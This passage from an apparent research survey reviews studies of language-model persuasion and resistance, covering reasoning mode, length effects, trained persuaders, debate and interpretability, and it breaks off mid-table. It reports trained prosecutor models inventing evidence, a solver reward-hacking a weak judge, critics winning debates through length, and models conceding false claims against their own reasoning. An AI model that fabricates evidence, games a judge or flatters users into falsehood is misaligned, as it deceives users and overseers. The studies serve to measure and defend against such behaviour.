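Changing only one setting of a model avoids many of these problems. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *Reasoning or Rambling?*, did this with reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. The study compared seven models in pairs. Three of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, could run with reasoning on or off. A persuader could send only its finished argument or include its thinking too.

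Reasoning made targets harder to persuade. In the 2026 revision, reasoning lowered targets' persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 or 10.4 percentage points, depending on the comparison. The first version reported drops of 7.8% and 29.7%, which may be relative changes, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. O4-mini and Gemini with reasoning on were the two most resistant targets when Llama-3-8B was the persuader.

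For persuaders, the effect of reasoning depended on whether the target saw the thinking. When the thinking was hidden, turning on reasoning changed the persuasion rate by −7.4% for Gemini, −1.9% for Qwen and +2.1% for Hunyuan. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that has thought about a false claim may include some of its doubts in the argument. Adding the thinking to the message raised the persuasion rate by an average of 21 percentage points.

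Both abilities had improved, but the first version called this a "fundamental trade-off", meaning that a designer who made an agent more persuasive might also have to accept a more sceptical one. The revision says that visible thinking helps a model persuade and reasoning helps it resist, though its conclusion still contains the word "trade-off".

Persuasiveness and resistance to persuasion don't necessarily go together, because they depended on different settings. A model was harder to persuade when it thought before answering, and it became more persuasive when it shared that thinking with another model. Turning on reasoning but keeping the thinking private would therefore make an agent harder to persuade and, on these results, change its persuasiveness little.

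The evidence on resistance is also less consistent for opinions. In an additional test, Zhao and colleagues measured how far targets moved on the −1 to 1 scale described earlier. When Qwen2.5-7B was the persuader, turning reasoning on cut Hunyuan's movement from 0.87 to 0.53. They present this as confirmation of the main result. With the other three persuaders, reasoning made almost no difference. Movement fell from 0.90 to 0.86 with one and from 0.90 to 0.87 with another, and stayed at 0.79 with the third.

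Reasoning doesn't help if the model reasons about the persuader's argument instead of the question. One target had to say which animals had been the source of most influenza pandemics, and the persuader argued for "humans". In its thinking, the target noted that the original host could be a bird or a pig. It then accepted the persuader's point that a virus only causes a pandemic once it has adapted to people, and chose "humans". The persuader had shifted the question from where the viruses came from to how they spread.

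Telling models without a reasoning mode to think step by step made them slightly harder to persuade, but a trained reasoning mode helped more. Zhao and colleagues also ranked their models by general ability, measured with a mathematics test. The weaker models were easier to persuade but not much worse at persuading others.

### Why visible thinking persuades

A target may be easier to persuade when it can follow the reasoning behind an argument, which would explain the gain of 21 percentage points. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took arguments that Hunyuan-7B had written for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced the thinking with other text. The replacement had as many tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) as the original, except when it was another model's thinking.

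| Text added to the argument | Persuasion rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| A meaningless filler symbol, repeated | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Showing real thinking produced a gain of 19.5 percentage points, but meaningless filler produced 16.0, and repeating the conclusion worked better than showing the thinking. Most of the benefit of showing the thinking may therefore have come from making the message longer.

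The content of the thinking still mattered, because adding thinking from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more capable model than Hunyuan, made Hunyuan's argument less persuasive than including no thinking. Gemini's text may have contradicted the argument or even stated that the assigned answer was wrong, which would give the target a good reason to reject the argument.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the length. With 20 tokens of filler, the persuasion rate was 47.0%, almost the same as with none. With 1,000 tokens it was 67.8%. Repeating the conclusion for just 20 tokens brought the rate to 62.3%, as high as filler did when it was as long as the original thinking, an average of 362 tokens.

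They interpret this as evidence that repetition persuades models, but their next test suggests otherwise. They kept the added text at 362 tokens and varied how many times the conclusion appeared, filling the remaining space with filler text. Stating it once gave a persuasion rate of 73% to 74%, depending on its position, and stating it ten times gave the same range. The combination of one more plain statement of the answer and a longer message helped, but further repetition added nothing.

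Nobody knows why filler works. The target may have learned to associate long answers with good ones. Or hundreds of meaningless tokens may interfere with how it processes the question, so that it falls back on the answer given in the message. Adding the same filler to a prompt with no argument would help distinguish these explanations. If the target also made many more mistakes on that prompt, the filler would be confusing it rather than persuading it.

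All of these tests used one pair of 7-billion-parameter models and exam questions that the target had first answered correctly. They are strong evidence that length can affect a small model's answers, but they don't show how much it affects current frontier models. Developers still have reason to run a length-matched control before concluding that an agent wins arguments because it reasons well. The tests also suggest that an attacker could use one agent to influence a group just by having it write more than the others.

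### Conclusions, explanations and warnings

Zhao and colleagues examined attention weights in Qwen2.5-7B, the target model, to see which parts of the persuader's argument influenced it. These weights control how much information the model takes from each token in its context at a given step. The researchers looked at six of the model's 28 layers just before it answered. In the final layer, each token of the persuader's conclusion received an average of 0.63% of the attention, and each token of the explanation received 0.03%. The researchers conclude that the model relied on confident statements and neglected the reasoning.

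These figures are averages per token, and an explanation is usually much longer than a conclusion, so the explanation as a whole might have received about as much attention as the conclusion. For example, a 20-token conclusion would receive 12.6% of the attention in total, and a 400-token explanation would receive 12%. The model could also have processed the explanation in earlier layers and carried the result forward, so that it didn't need to attend to the explanation just before answering.

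In a follow-up test, Zhao and colleagues prevented the model from reading the tokens that stated the conclusion but let it read the explanation. The model was no longer persuaded. This test is better evidence than the attention weights because it changes what the model can use. But the hidden tokens may have included the only statement of which answer the persuader wanted. A person who read an argument with its conclusion blacked out might also fail to adopt that conclusion. The researchers acknowledge this problem and describe both analyses as diagnostic.

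They used the idea to design a warning for the target's prompt. It tells the target to identify misleading or irrelevant statements in the other participant's message, explain why these shouldn't affect its reasoning, and then answer from facts and its own knowledge. With the warning, Llama-3-8B persuaded several targets less often, and they kept a larger share of their correct answers.

Part of the improvement may have come from reasoning rather than the warning, because the new prompt had the model write an evaluation before answering, while the ordinary prompt asked for only a single-letter answer. Testing a prompt that asks for the same amount of writing but doesn't mention misleading statements would show how much each contributed.

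Zhao and colleagues say that the warning can also suppress useful changes of mind. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off between resistance and receptivity with similar instructions. This trade-off is unrelated to how persuasive the model is.

### Training one ability and testing the other

The most direct test of whether persuasion skill affects resistance would be to train a model to persuade and then try to persuade it. None of the experiments above did this. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) comes close, since it examines whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can improve persuasion. But Llama-3.1-8B was the target in every experiment, so the trained model was tested only as a persuader.

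Training a model to persuade could plausibly make it either easier or harder to persuade. If it is rewarded for defending whatever answer it is assigned, it may become less sensitive to whether an answer is true, and so accept false ones more readily. Or it may learn what makes a weak argument sound convincing and become better at spotting one. The effects of reasoning mode are little help in predicting which would happen, because turning it on doesn't teach the model anything new.

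A good experiment would measure how well a model persuades and how well it resists persuasion, before and after training, with the same persuaders and targets each time. It would need a second copy of the model given the same amount of training on an unrelated task, because any extra training might change how readily a model abandons its answers. The persuaders should sometimes argue for the right answer, to test whether a model rewarded for never conceding has only become less willing to change its answers, even when they are wrong.

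## Training models to persuade and to resist

A model can learn to persuade without ever seeing an example of a good argument. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt, and a second model can provide one cheaply:

1. The persuader receives a question and an answer to argue for, and writes several different messages.
2. A target model, whose parameters stay fixed, reads each message and answers the question.
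3. A program rewards each message, for example with 1 if the target switched to the persuader's answer and 0 if it didn't.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the persuader's parameters so that messages like the successful ones become more likely.

Several of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares messages written for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

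If one of four messages succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6. Training makes the successful message more likely and the others less likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the persuader learns nothing from that question.

The reward depends only on the target's answer, so a sound argument and an invented one earn the same reward if they change that answer in the same way.

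### How much training helps a persuader

In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader with this kind of loop. Its success rate against the model it trained against rose from about 24% to over 93%. Experiments with prompted persuaders can therefore greatly underestimate how easily a model gives up a correct answer. The persuader also succeeded in 83%, 79% and 25% of cases against three models that were not used in its training.

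The 25% figure was against GPT-4o-mini, which was also the hardest model to mislead in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Training with a curriculum, which normally moves from easier to harder material, raised the figure to 38%. One likely reason is that a model early in training rarely persuades a resistant target, so it has few successes to learn from. For example, if each message has a 5% chance of success, all four messages would fail on 81% of questions.

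Even 38% is far below 93%. This may be because GPT-4o-mini is hard to persuade, or because the persuader learned tricks that work mainly on the model it practised on. Training a persuader directly against GPT-4o-mini would help show which, because a success rate near 90% would suggest that the tricks transfer poorly.

*One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of poor transfer. It studied models that learn to deal with users by practising on a single model that plays the user. The trained models exploited that model's most typical behaviour and did poorly with other simulated users and with real people.

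Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, got better results with a small persuader trained on scenarios from healthcare, finance and other areas, in which the target had a hidden psychological reason for resisting. Part of the persuader's reward came from probing the target's attitude after each turn. It won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained model. Against two 2026 models that it hadn't trained against, it succeeded in 75% and 45% of conversations. The target in the 75% case was probably easier to convince, since a persuader is unlikely to be more skilful against an unfamiliar model than against the one it trained with.

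### What an ideal persuader could gain from a rational listener

In their 2011 theory of Bayesian persuasion, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out the most a persuader could gain from a listener who reasons perfectly. In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, and a judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. With no further evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation revealed the whole truth, the judge would convict the 30 who are guilty.

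The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that reveals only part of the truth. Suppose it always incriminates a guilty defendant, but also incriminates three in seven of the innocent ones:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Clearing | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The judge knows exactly how the investigation works. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is 30 in 60, which is just enough to convict. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions even though everyone knows that only 30 defendants are guilty. In general, if the judge would otherwise acquit:

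highest conviction rate = prior probability of guilt / probability needed to convict

With a prior of 10%, the prosecutor could get at most 20 convictions in 100. With a prior of 40%, it would be 80.

The prosecutor has changed the judge's decisions but not the judge's average belief. The judge now sees a 50% chance of guilt in 60 cases and a 0% chance in the other 40, which averages to the original 30%. No selection of evidence can shift this average if the listener knows how the persuader selects it. The investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate either, since the verdicts in the table are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

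All this depends on the prosecutor committing in advance to the design of the investigation and to reporting its results, whatever they are. A persuader in a chat makes no such commitment. If a prosecutor who always wants a conviction could just assert that the defendant is guilty, a rational judge would learn nothing from it.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* uses the theory as a framework for training. The researchers measured how far a persuader shifted Llama-3.1-8B's support for claims from debate websites and similar collections, using a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from 2025, shifted it by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, to persuade the same target. Training raised its average shift over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points, but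 its effect with a single message stayed close to zero.

The trained model also did better against two targets it hadn't been trained to persuade. Against Mistral-7B its gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 points, and against Qwen2.5-7B from 0.80 to 0.87. But the choice of target mattered more than the training. Before training, the small persuader moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

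The setup only loosely matches the theory. Many of the claims were matters of opinion, with no true state of the world for a listener to estimate, and the persuaders didn't commit to a rule for revealing information. The results show that training improves persuasion, but not that the small model learned anything close to the ideal strategy.

### When inventing evidence pays

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as prosecutors and recorded what they learned to do. They used 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so any claim not on the list was invented. A much larger model played the juror and gave a probability of guilt after each of three arguments.

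The reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. After 100 training steps, both prosecutors raised the stubborn juror's probability by 86 points on average, to about 96%. Before training, they had raised it by 49 and 37 points.

A rational juror who started with an accurate 10% probability of guilt, and who knew how the prosecutor chose the evidence, would still average 10% at the end. The actual juror's average rose, so it was far from this ideal even before training. Some of the increase may have been reasonable, though, because the juror was told to start at 10%, and that figure wasn't an estimate of how many of these defendants were guilty.

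Much of the improvement came with invented evidence. Although its prompt required honesty about what it presented, the prosecutor facing the stubborn juror made up about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. In a pre-1914 case about a sailor's stolen bag, it cited a handwritten note that nobody had found and surveillance video from a pub. It also told the juror what probability of guilt to hold.

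The prosecutor fabricated evidence most often when the juror was hardest to convince. By the end of training, it invented evidence in 73% of trials with the neutral juror and in nearly all trials with the stubborn one. This makes sense given the reward, because the prosecutor gains little by honestly presenting a weak case to a juror who discounts weak evidence, but it can make an invented confession as strong as necessary.

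The design made fabricating evidence unusually effective. The juror was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true. The stubborn juror was also told to demand decisive, corroborated proof. A juror who followed both instructions would resist honest but incomplete cases and believe fabricated ones. The experiment is good evidence that training leads models to lie when lying is rewarded, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the target can check or doubt a claim.

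Without further training, the models also invented more facts in other tasks, both when they played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house and when they played a nutritionist advising a patient.

Wei and colleagues also examined whether the reward favours particular tactics. Across 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror, inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and dictating the verdict were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final probability of guilt. Some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with a higher probability. Honest persuasion could therefore earn reward too, but the model received no extra reward for being honest.

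A model might invent evidence knowingly, or it might lose track of what is on the list. To find out which, the researchers asked the prosecutor model whether invented claims were accurate facts about the case. Inventions from late in training were easier to recognise as false, but later versions of the model were worse at recognising them. All versions made more errors when answering mid-trial, as the prosecutor, than when answering outside the trial.

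The researchers conclude that some of the fabrication is unnoticed by the model rather than deliberate. Answers given outside the trial are better evidence for this than answers given during it, because a model that has learned to win as prosecutor might keep defending a claim in that role even if it could recognise elsewhere that the claim is false.

### What reduced fabrication

Giving the models a list of permitted and forbidden tactics reduced the number of kinds of forbidden tactic used per trial by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. When the researchers also fine-tuned the models on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 45% and 16%. Training on the juror's belief alone then removed most of this benefit. The models sometimes correctly identified the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning, then used them anyway in their arguments.

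The models learned to recognise made-up claims almost perfectly, but they used forbidden tactics about as often as before. They were better able to avoid lying, but were still rewarded for it.

Changing the reward worked better. A second model read each argument and subtracted a penalty:

reward = rise in the juror's belief − 0.3 × (number of kinds of forbidden tactic used)

The penalty cut forbidden tactics by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger, or by 72% and 60% when the models had first learned from the honest examples. It also made the models less persuasive. With the penalty alone, their effect on the juror grew by 26% to 27% over training, compared with 76% and 132% in the original runs. Learning from the honest examples first restored some of the lost persuasiveness, especially for the larger model.

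Distortion, which includes inventing evidence, was harder to remove than coercion, and the formula may explain why. A prosecutor facing the stubborn juror can gain up to 0.9, so the gain from a fabrication that adds more than 0.3 still outweighs the penalty. The penalty also applies only once per trial to each kind of tactic, so a prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing each false claim might work better, though nobody in this study tried it.

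The same model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the forbidden tactics in the final results, so a prosecutor could have learned to hide its tactics from that model. Human annotators reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 trials and agreed with 95% of them, which is some evidence against this. Some of those trials involved prosecutors trained with the penalty, but 30 trials is a small sample for finding well-hidden distortions.

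### Why an opponent changes the result

None of these persuaders faced anyone arguing the other side, and without an opponent, arguing for the truth may be only a small advantage. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, models persuaded people equally well of true and false answers when the people were initially unsure. The models were less persuasive when arguing for false answers than for true ones only if people were already confident of the truth.

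In debate, two models argue for different answers before a less knowledgeable judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Debate is meant to give truth more of an advantage, since they assumed that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea with models that are now several generations old. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see. After three rounds of argument, the judge chose between two possible answers to a question about the story. For comparison, the researchers also tested a single adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

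| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Two debaters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the persuaders more persuasive without training them. They had each persuader write up to 16 versions of an argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. As the persuaders became more persuasive, the judge became more accurate with debaters but less accurate with advisers.

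The single adviser's result follows from simple arithmetic. Half of the advisers argue for the right answer and half for the wrong one, so:

judge's accuracy = (share convinced by advisers who are right + share not convinced by advisers who are wrong) / 2

Suppose advisers who are right convince the judge 70% of the time and advisers who are wrong 50% of the time. The judge's accuracy is then 60%. If better arguments raise both rates to 95%, accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

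Only one debater can win, so the result depends on how persuasive each is relative to the other. Skill helps the debater with the right answer more, because that debater has more good material to work with. It can cite passages in the story that support its answer and point out what the opponent's misleading argument leaves out. In the tournament that Khan and colleagues ran between 20 versions of the debaters, the better a debater was overall, the greater its advantage when it was assigned the right answer.

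This was partly due to a separate program that compared the debaters' quotations with the story and marked the genuine ones. The judge was told to trust only those. The prosecutors at the Old Bailey faced no such check and no defence lawyer. A defence lawyer with the same list of evidence could have pointed out that there was no video.

### Debate under training

Later results are mixed. Carro and colleagues' summary of the literature says that short debates didn't help judges in early experiments, but that debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. They also cite theoretical work in which a judge's systematic errors let dishonest debaters win. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four contests between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in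 skill, but the overseer did worse in all four contests as the gap grew.

Picking the best of 16 arguments is a mild form of optimisation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger one, reinforcement learning. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the answers were right. The judge's verdict was the only reward. The researchers withheld the correct answers from the models and used them to check the judge.

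Without an opponent, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task better.

In the debate version, a copy of the solver criticised each solution before the judge decided, and its reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver stayed near its best accuracy instead of declining. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the decline matters more in practice, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should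 stop.

When the critic had no length limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers fixed this by setting a limit of at most 150 words and penalising longer criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is probably the normal outcome of debate training without such measures. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

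An opponent therefore helps only if winning depends on the substance of the argument. The critic could win through length instead, as persuaders could in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Mathematics also suits debate unusually well, because a critic can point to a single wrong line. Debates about which of two historical accounts is more reliable, for example, might go differently.

### Training a model to resist and to accept

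The other approach is to train the target. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues showed in 2024 that this training has to cover both resisting and accepting persuasion, because models trained only to resist became bad at accepting corrections, and models trained only to accept became easier to mislead. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, had models discuss questions in dialogues with several possible replies at each turn. It then taught a model to prefer the replies that led to right answers, whether that meant keeping its answer or changing it. Balanced training gave the best results when a test contained both helpful and misleading persuasion.

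Balanced training also helped teams of models. When a strong model and a weak one worked together without this training, the pair's accuracy depended on which model answered first. After the training, the order mattered less, and the stronger model more consistently improved the weaker one's performance.

Tan and colleagues took the idea further with a test called DuET-PD and a training method, Holistic DPO. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same conversation and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. The researchers built the pairs from conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, in which prewritten messages argued for a right or wrong answer over three turns. Each turn produced two pairs:

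- **The reply:** GPT-4o-mini wrote an ideal response, which rebutted a misleading message or accepted a correct one. The training preferred it to Llama's own response.
- **The answer:** after the ideal response, the training preferred the right answer to the question.

One version of the training data contained only misleading messages, while Holistic DPO used both kinds. The tests covered exam questions with up to ten options and safety questions with one safe answer. The table shows the results converted to resistance and receptivity.

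| Llama-3.1-8B | Exam: resistance | Exam: receptivity | Safety: resistance | Safety: receptivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3% | 99% | 6% | 72% |
| Told to be cautious but accept correct information | 5% | 99% | 19% | 87% |
| Trained only to resist | 93% | 14% | 99% | 1% |
| Holistic DPO | 26% | 89% | 86% | 70% |

Training models only to resist persuasion overcorrected because every message in the data that argued for another answer was wrong. A model could get every training pair right by rejecting all disagreement, without considering the question. When half of the messages are right, that rule fails, and the model has to rely on something that differs between right and wrong messages.

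On the safety questions, Holistic DPO raised resistance by 80 percentage points and left receptivity almost unchanged. That is far better than the trade-off Hussain and Nielbo found for instructions. Tan and colleagues describe the result as an improvement in both directions, because accuracy after correct messages rose from 92% to 97%. But the trained model also got more questions right before any persuasion (89%, up from 72%), and the share of its errors that it corrected fell slightly. That share is based on only about 50 questions, because the model made few errors.

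The model may have simply learned to pick the safest option rather than to judge arguments. On the safety questions, misleading messages always argued for an unsafe answer and corrective messages always argued for the safe one. A model that picked the safest option would therefore resist the misleading messages and accept the corrective ones, however good the arguments were.

No such shortcut is available on the exam questions, and the method helped much less there. Resistance rose by 23 points, but receptivity fell by 9. Llama-3.1-8B could answer only about 37% of these questions on its own, so it often couldn't distinguish correct messages from incorrect ones. Preference training can teach a model to use its existing knowledge when someone disagrees, but it doesn't add knowledge the model lacks.

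### Defences that haven't met a trained persuader

Tan and colleagues tested their model on new questions, but the test messages used the same tactics as the training messages, and most came from the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned models to name the tactic in a prewritten argument and keep the correct answer. Their examples only train models to resist, so they risk the same overcorrection.

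*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) gives better evidence that a defence can work against kinds of persuasion that weren't used in training. The researchers added a small set of trainable parameters to four models and trained them to resist two of three kinds of appeal (to credibility, emotion or logic), then tested the models on the third. Accuracy under the unfamiliar appeals rose by 8.5 to 45.2 percentage points, and the models kept at least 89% of the answers they gave without persuasion.

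These appeals still came from a fixed set, and nobody had optimised them against the defended model. The same is true of the appeals used to test the other defences here. A trained persuader would look for appeals that still work. In Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues' work, the target withstood most attempts before the persuader was trained and very few afterwards. A defence that stops prewritten arguments might fail just as badly against a trained persuader.

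In a fair test, researchers would finish training the defended model, keep it fixed, and then train a new persuader against it until the persuader stopped improving. They would also need to measure receptivity and include some targets with access to the evidence, because, given Wei and colleagues' results, the new persuader would probably learn to invent facts.

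## Evidence from inside the model on whether beliefs change

A model that switches its answer for Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney may now be treating Sydney as the capital, or it may just be agreeing with the other side. The before-and-after test counts both as persuasion, but they have different consequences. Suppose the model next books a flight for someone visiting the Australian parliament. If it only conceded the point, it should still book a flight to Canberra. If the argument changed how it works out the answer, it may book one to Sydney, and later steps will build on the mistake.

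A fresh conversation should undo both a concession and a change of view, because the argument is no longer in the model's context. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look while the argument is still there. Xu and colleagues did this with their separate check after each turn. Others have read the reasoning a model writes before it replies, or measured its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

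### Reasoning that contradicts the reply

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models hold a correct position against someone who won't accept it. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure of a false belief, for example that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. For up to 25 turns, it read each reply and wrote a new one-sentence challenge, using any of 23 fallacies or plain disagreement. A judge, also Claude Sonnet 5, ended the conversation if the target model stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. The researchers used 100 questions with a false factual assumption and 100 that rested on a stereotype. The table shows how often each model had given in.

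| Target model | Facts, 5 turns | Facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model did not answer correctly to begin with. A cumulative count can only rise with more turns, but the rise can be large. GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed none of the stereotypes after five turns, but had endorsed one in five by the end.

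The simulated user was also more persuasive when it adapted to the target's replies. Within five turns, DeepSeek gave in to the adaptive user on 50% of the factual questions, compared with 20% for fixed scripts from an older test. Across the models, positions weakened after 44% of emotional appeals and 20% of logical ones. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotional appeals when the target was already wavering.

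Reasoning was available for three of these four models. When a model gave in on a fact, its reasoning for that turn still contained the correct position in 83% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek and 50% for Claude. On stereotypes, the figures were 87% for Gemini, 84% for DeepSeek and 65% for Claude, though Claude's comes from only 17 cases. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek gave in on the twelfth turn. In its reasoning, it described agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply didn't include one.

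Tang and colleagues conclude that the models give in to please the user, not because they have lost the correct answer. The traffic-light case fits this conclusion well. The percentages are weaker evidence, because a model can mention the correct position in its reasoning and then come to reject it.

The conclusion also seems to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' finding that a user's false claim moved answers about as much when only a private grader would see them. But both results could be right. Shapira and colleagues told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have removed any reason to please the user. Their models also did not face 25 turns of pressure.

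### Whether the decision comes before the reasoning

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only if it is related to how the model reached its answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested this in debates between three copies of the same model, on 2,400 questions about knowledge, morals and safety. The researchers took cases in which an agent changed its answer after reading its peers' responses, went back to the point before it had written any reasoning, and forced it to answer immediately. In the control condition, the agents reconsidered their answers without seeing each other's.

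| Model | Forced answer matched the later one: debate | Forced answer matched the later one: control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

So in roughly half or more of the answer changes that followed a debate, the new answer was available before the reasoning that supposedly led to it, and that reasoning may have justified the choice instead of producing it.

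But the early answer looks more like a strong leaning that further text can disturb than a settled decision. When the researchers inserted Qwen's reasoning about an unrelated question before forcing the answer, the gap between debate and control fell from 43 percentage points to 4.6. Neutral filler of the same length barely changed the gap.

### Cutting the model off from the message

A more direct method is to block the peer's message inside the model and see whether the old answer returns. In most language models, information passes from earlier text to later text only through attention. Batra and colleagues turned off attention to the messages of the peers who disagreed, and measured how strongly the model preferred the peer's answer to its own earlier one:

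margin = log(probability of the peer's answer) − log(probability of its own earlier answer)

They then compared blocking the message with replacing it by meaningless filler:

share of influence removed = (margin with message − margin with message blocked) / (margin with message − margin with filler)

The results were 132% for Llama, 117% for Gemma and 80% for Qwen, where 100% means that blocking the message has the same effect as replacing it. These results are evidence of cause, unlike the attention weights that Zhao and colleagues examined.

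For Llama and Gemma, the result is little more than a check that the method works, since earlier text can influence later text almost only through attention. The Qwen result is more informative because 24 of the model's 32 layers carry earlier text forward in a running summary that blocking attention doesn't affect. In Qwen, a fifth of the peer's influence survived, and a safety tool that only tracks attention would miss this remaining influence.

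Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, found that peers' answers influence Llama-3.1-8B's own answer at around layers 14 to 18 of its 32. They saved the model's activations while it answered a question alone, then pasted them into a run in which three other models argued for a wrong answer. Pasting them at layer 12 or earlier had no effect, because later layers still picked up the peers' answer. Pasting them at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the lost probability of the correct answer.

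The researchers also tested base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to be helpful assistants. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base model followed wrong peers at least as often as the finished assistant did, so training models to please people can't fully explain this behavior.

Shapira and colleagues found further evidence that following a user and learning from a source are related. In two small models, they zeroed the 1,000 weights (individual parameters) that contributed most to following a user's unsupported claims. The models then followed users less but also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. Their general abilities barely changed. However, the overlap might lie in a late step that turns an answer named in the context into the model's output, which a model would also need if it conceded without changing its belief.

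The mechanism may also depend on the kind of pressure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that a bare "Are you sure?" acts through different attention heads than a stated wrong opinion does.

### A fact that nobody mentions

Researchers often read activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

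probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b))

Here the a's are activations, and training sets the w's and b. A version with four outputs can predict which of four options is correct. Kumarappan and Mujoo trained one on questions that Llama answered alone, then applied it to cases where peers argued for a wrong answer. Its accuracy at the final layer fell to 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it often predicted a wrong answer. They interpret this as the wrong answer replacing the right one inside the model.

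But at the final layer, the model is about to write its answer, so the probe may only detect the letter that comes next. Ni and Zou (2026) showed this problem with a control in *Silent Dissent*. They told agents which letter to report, regardless of their own answer, and then tried to recover each agent's own letter from its activations. They succeeded in 0 of 1,000 cases.

They therefore looked for something the model has to use to answer but never writes. To name the country of Marie Curie's birth city, for example, a model has to get from Curie to Warsaw and then from Warsaw to Poland. An agent first answered such a question alone, and then three scripted peers all gave the same wrong country. Just before the agent answered again, the researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words its activations favoured. They measured how often the unstated city ranked in the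 top 100 of at least 128,000 tokens, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated city.

The table shows this signal for agents that gave in, both when they could see their own first answer and when the researchers hid it.

| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Signal | Gave in, answer hidden | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
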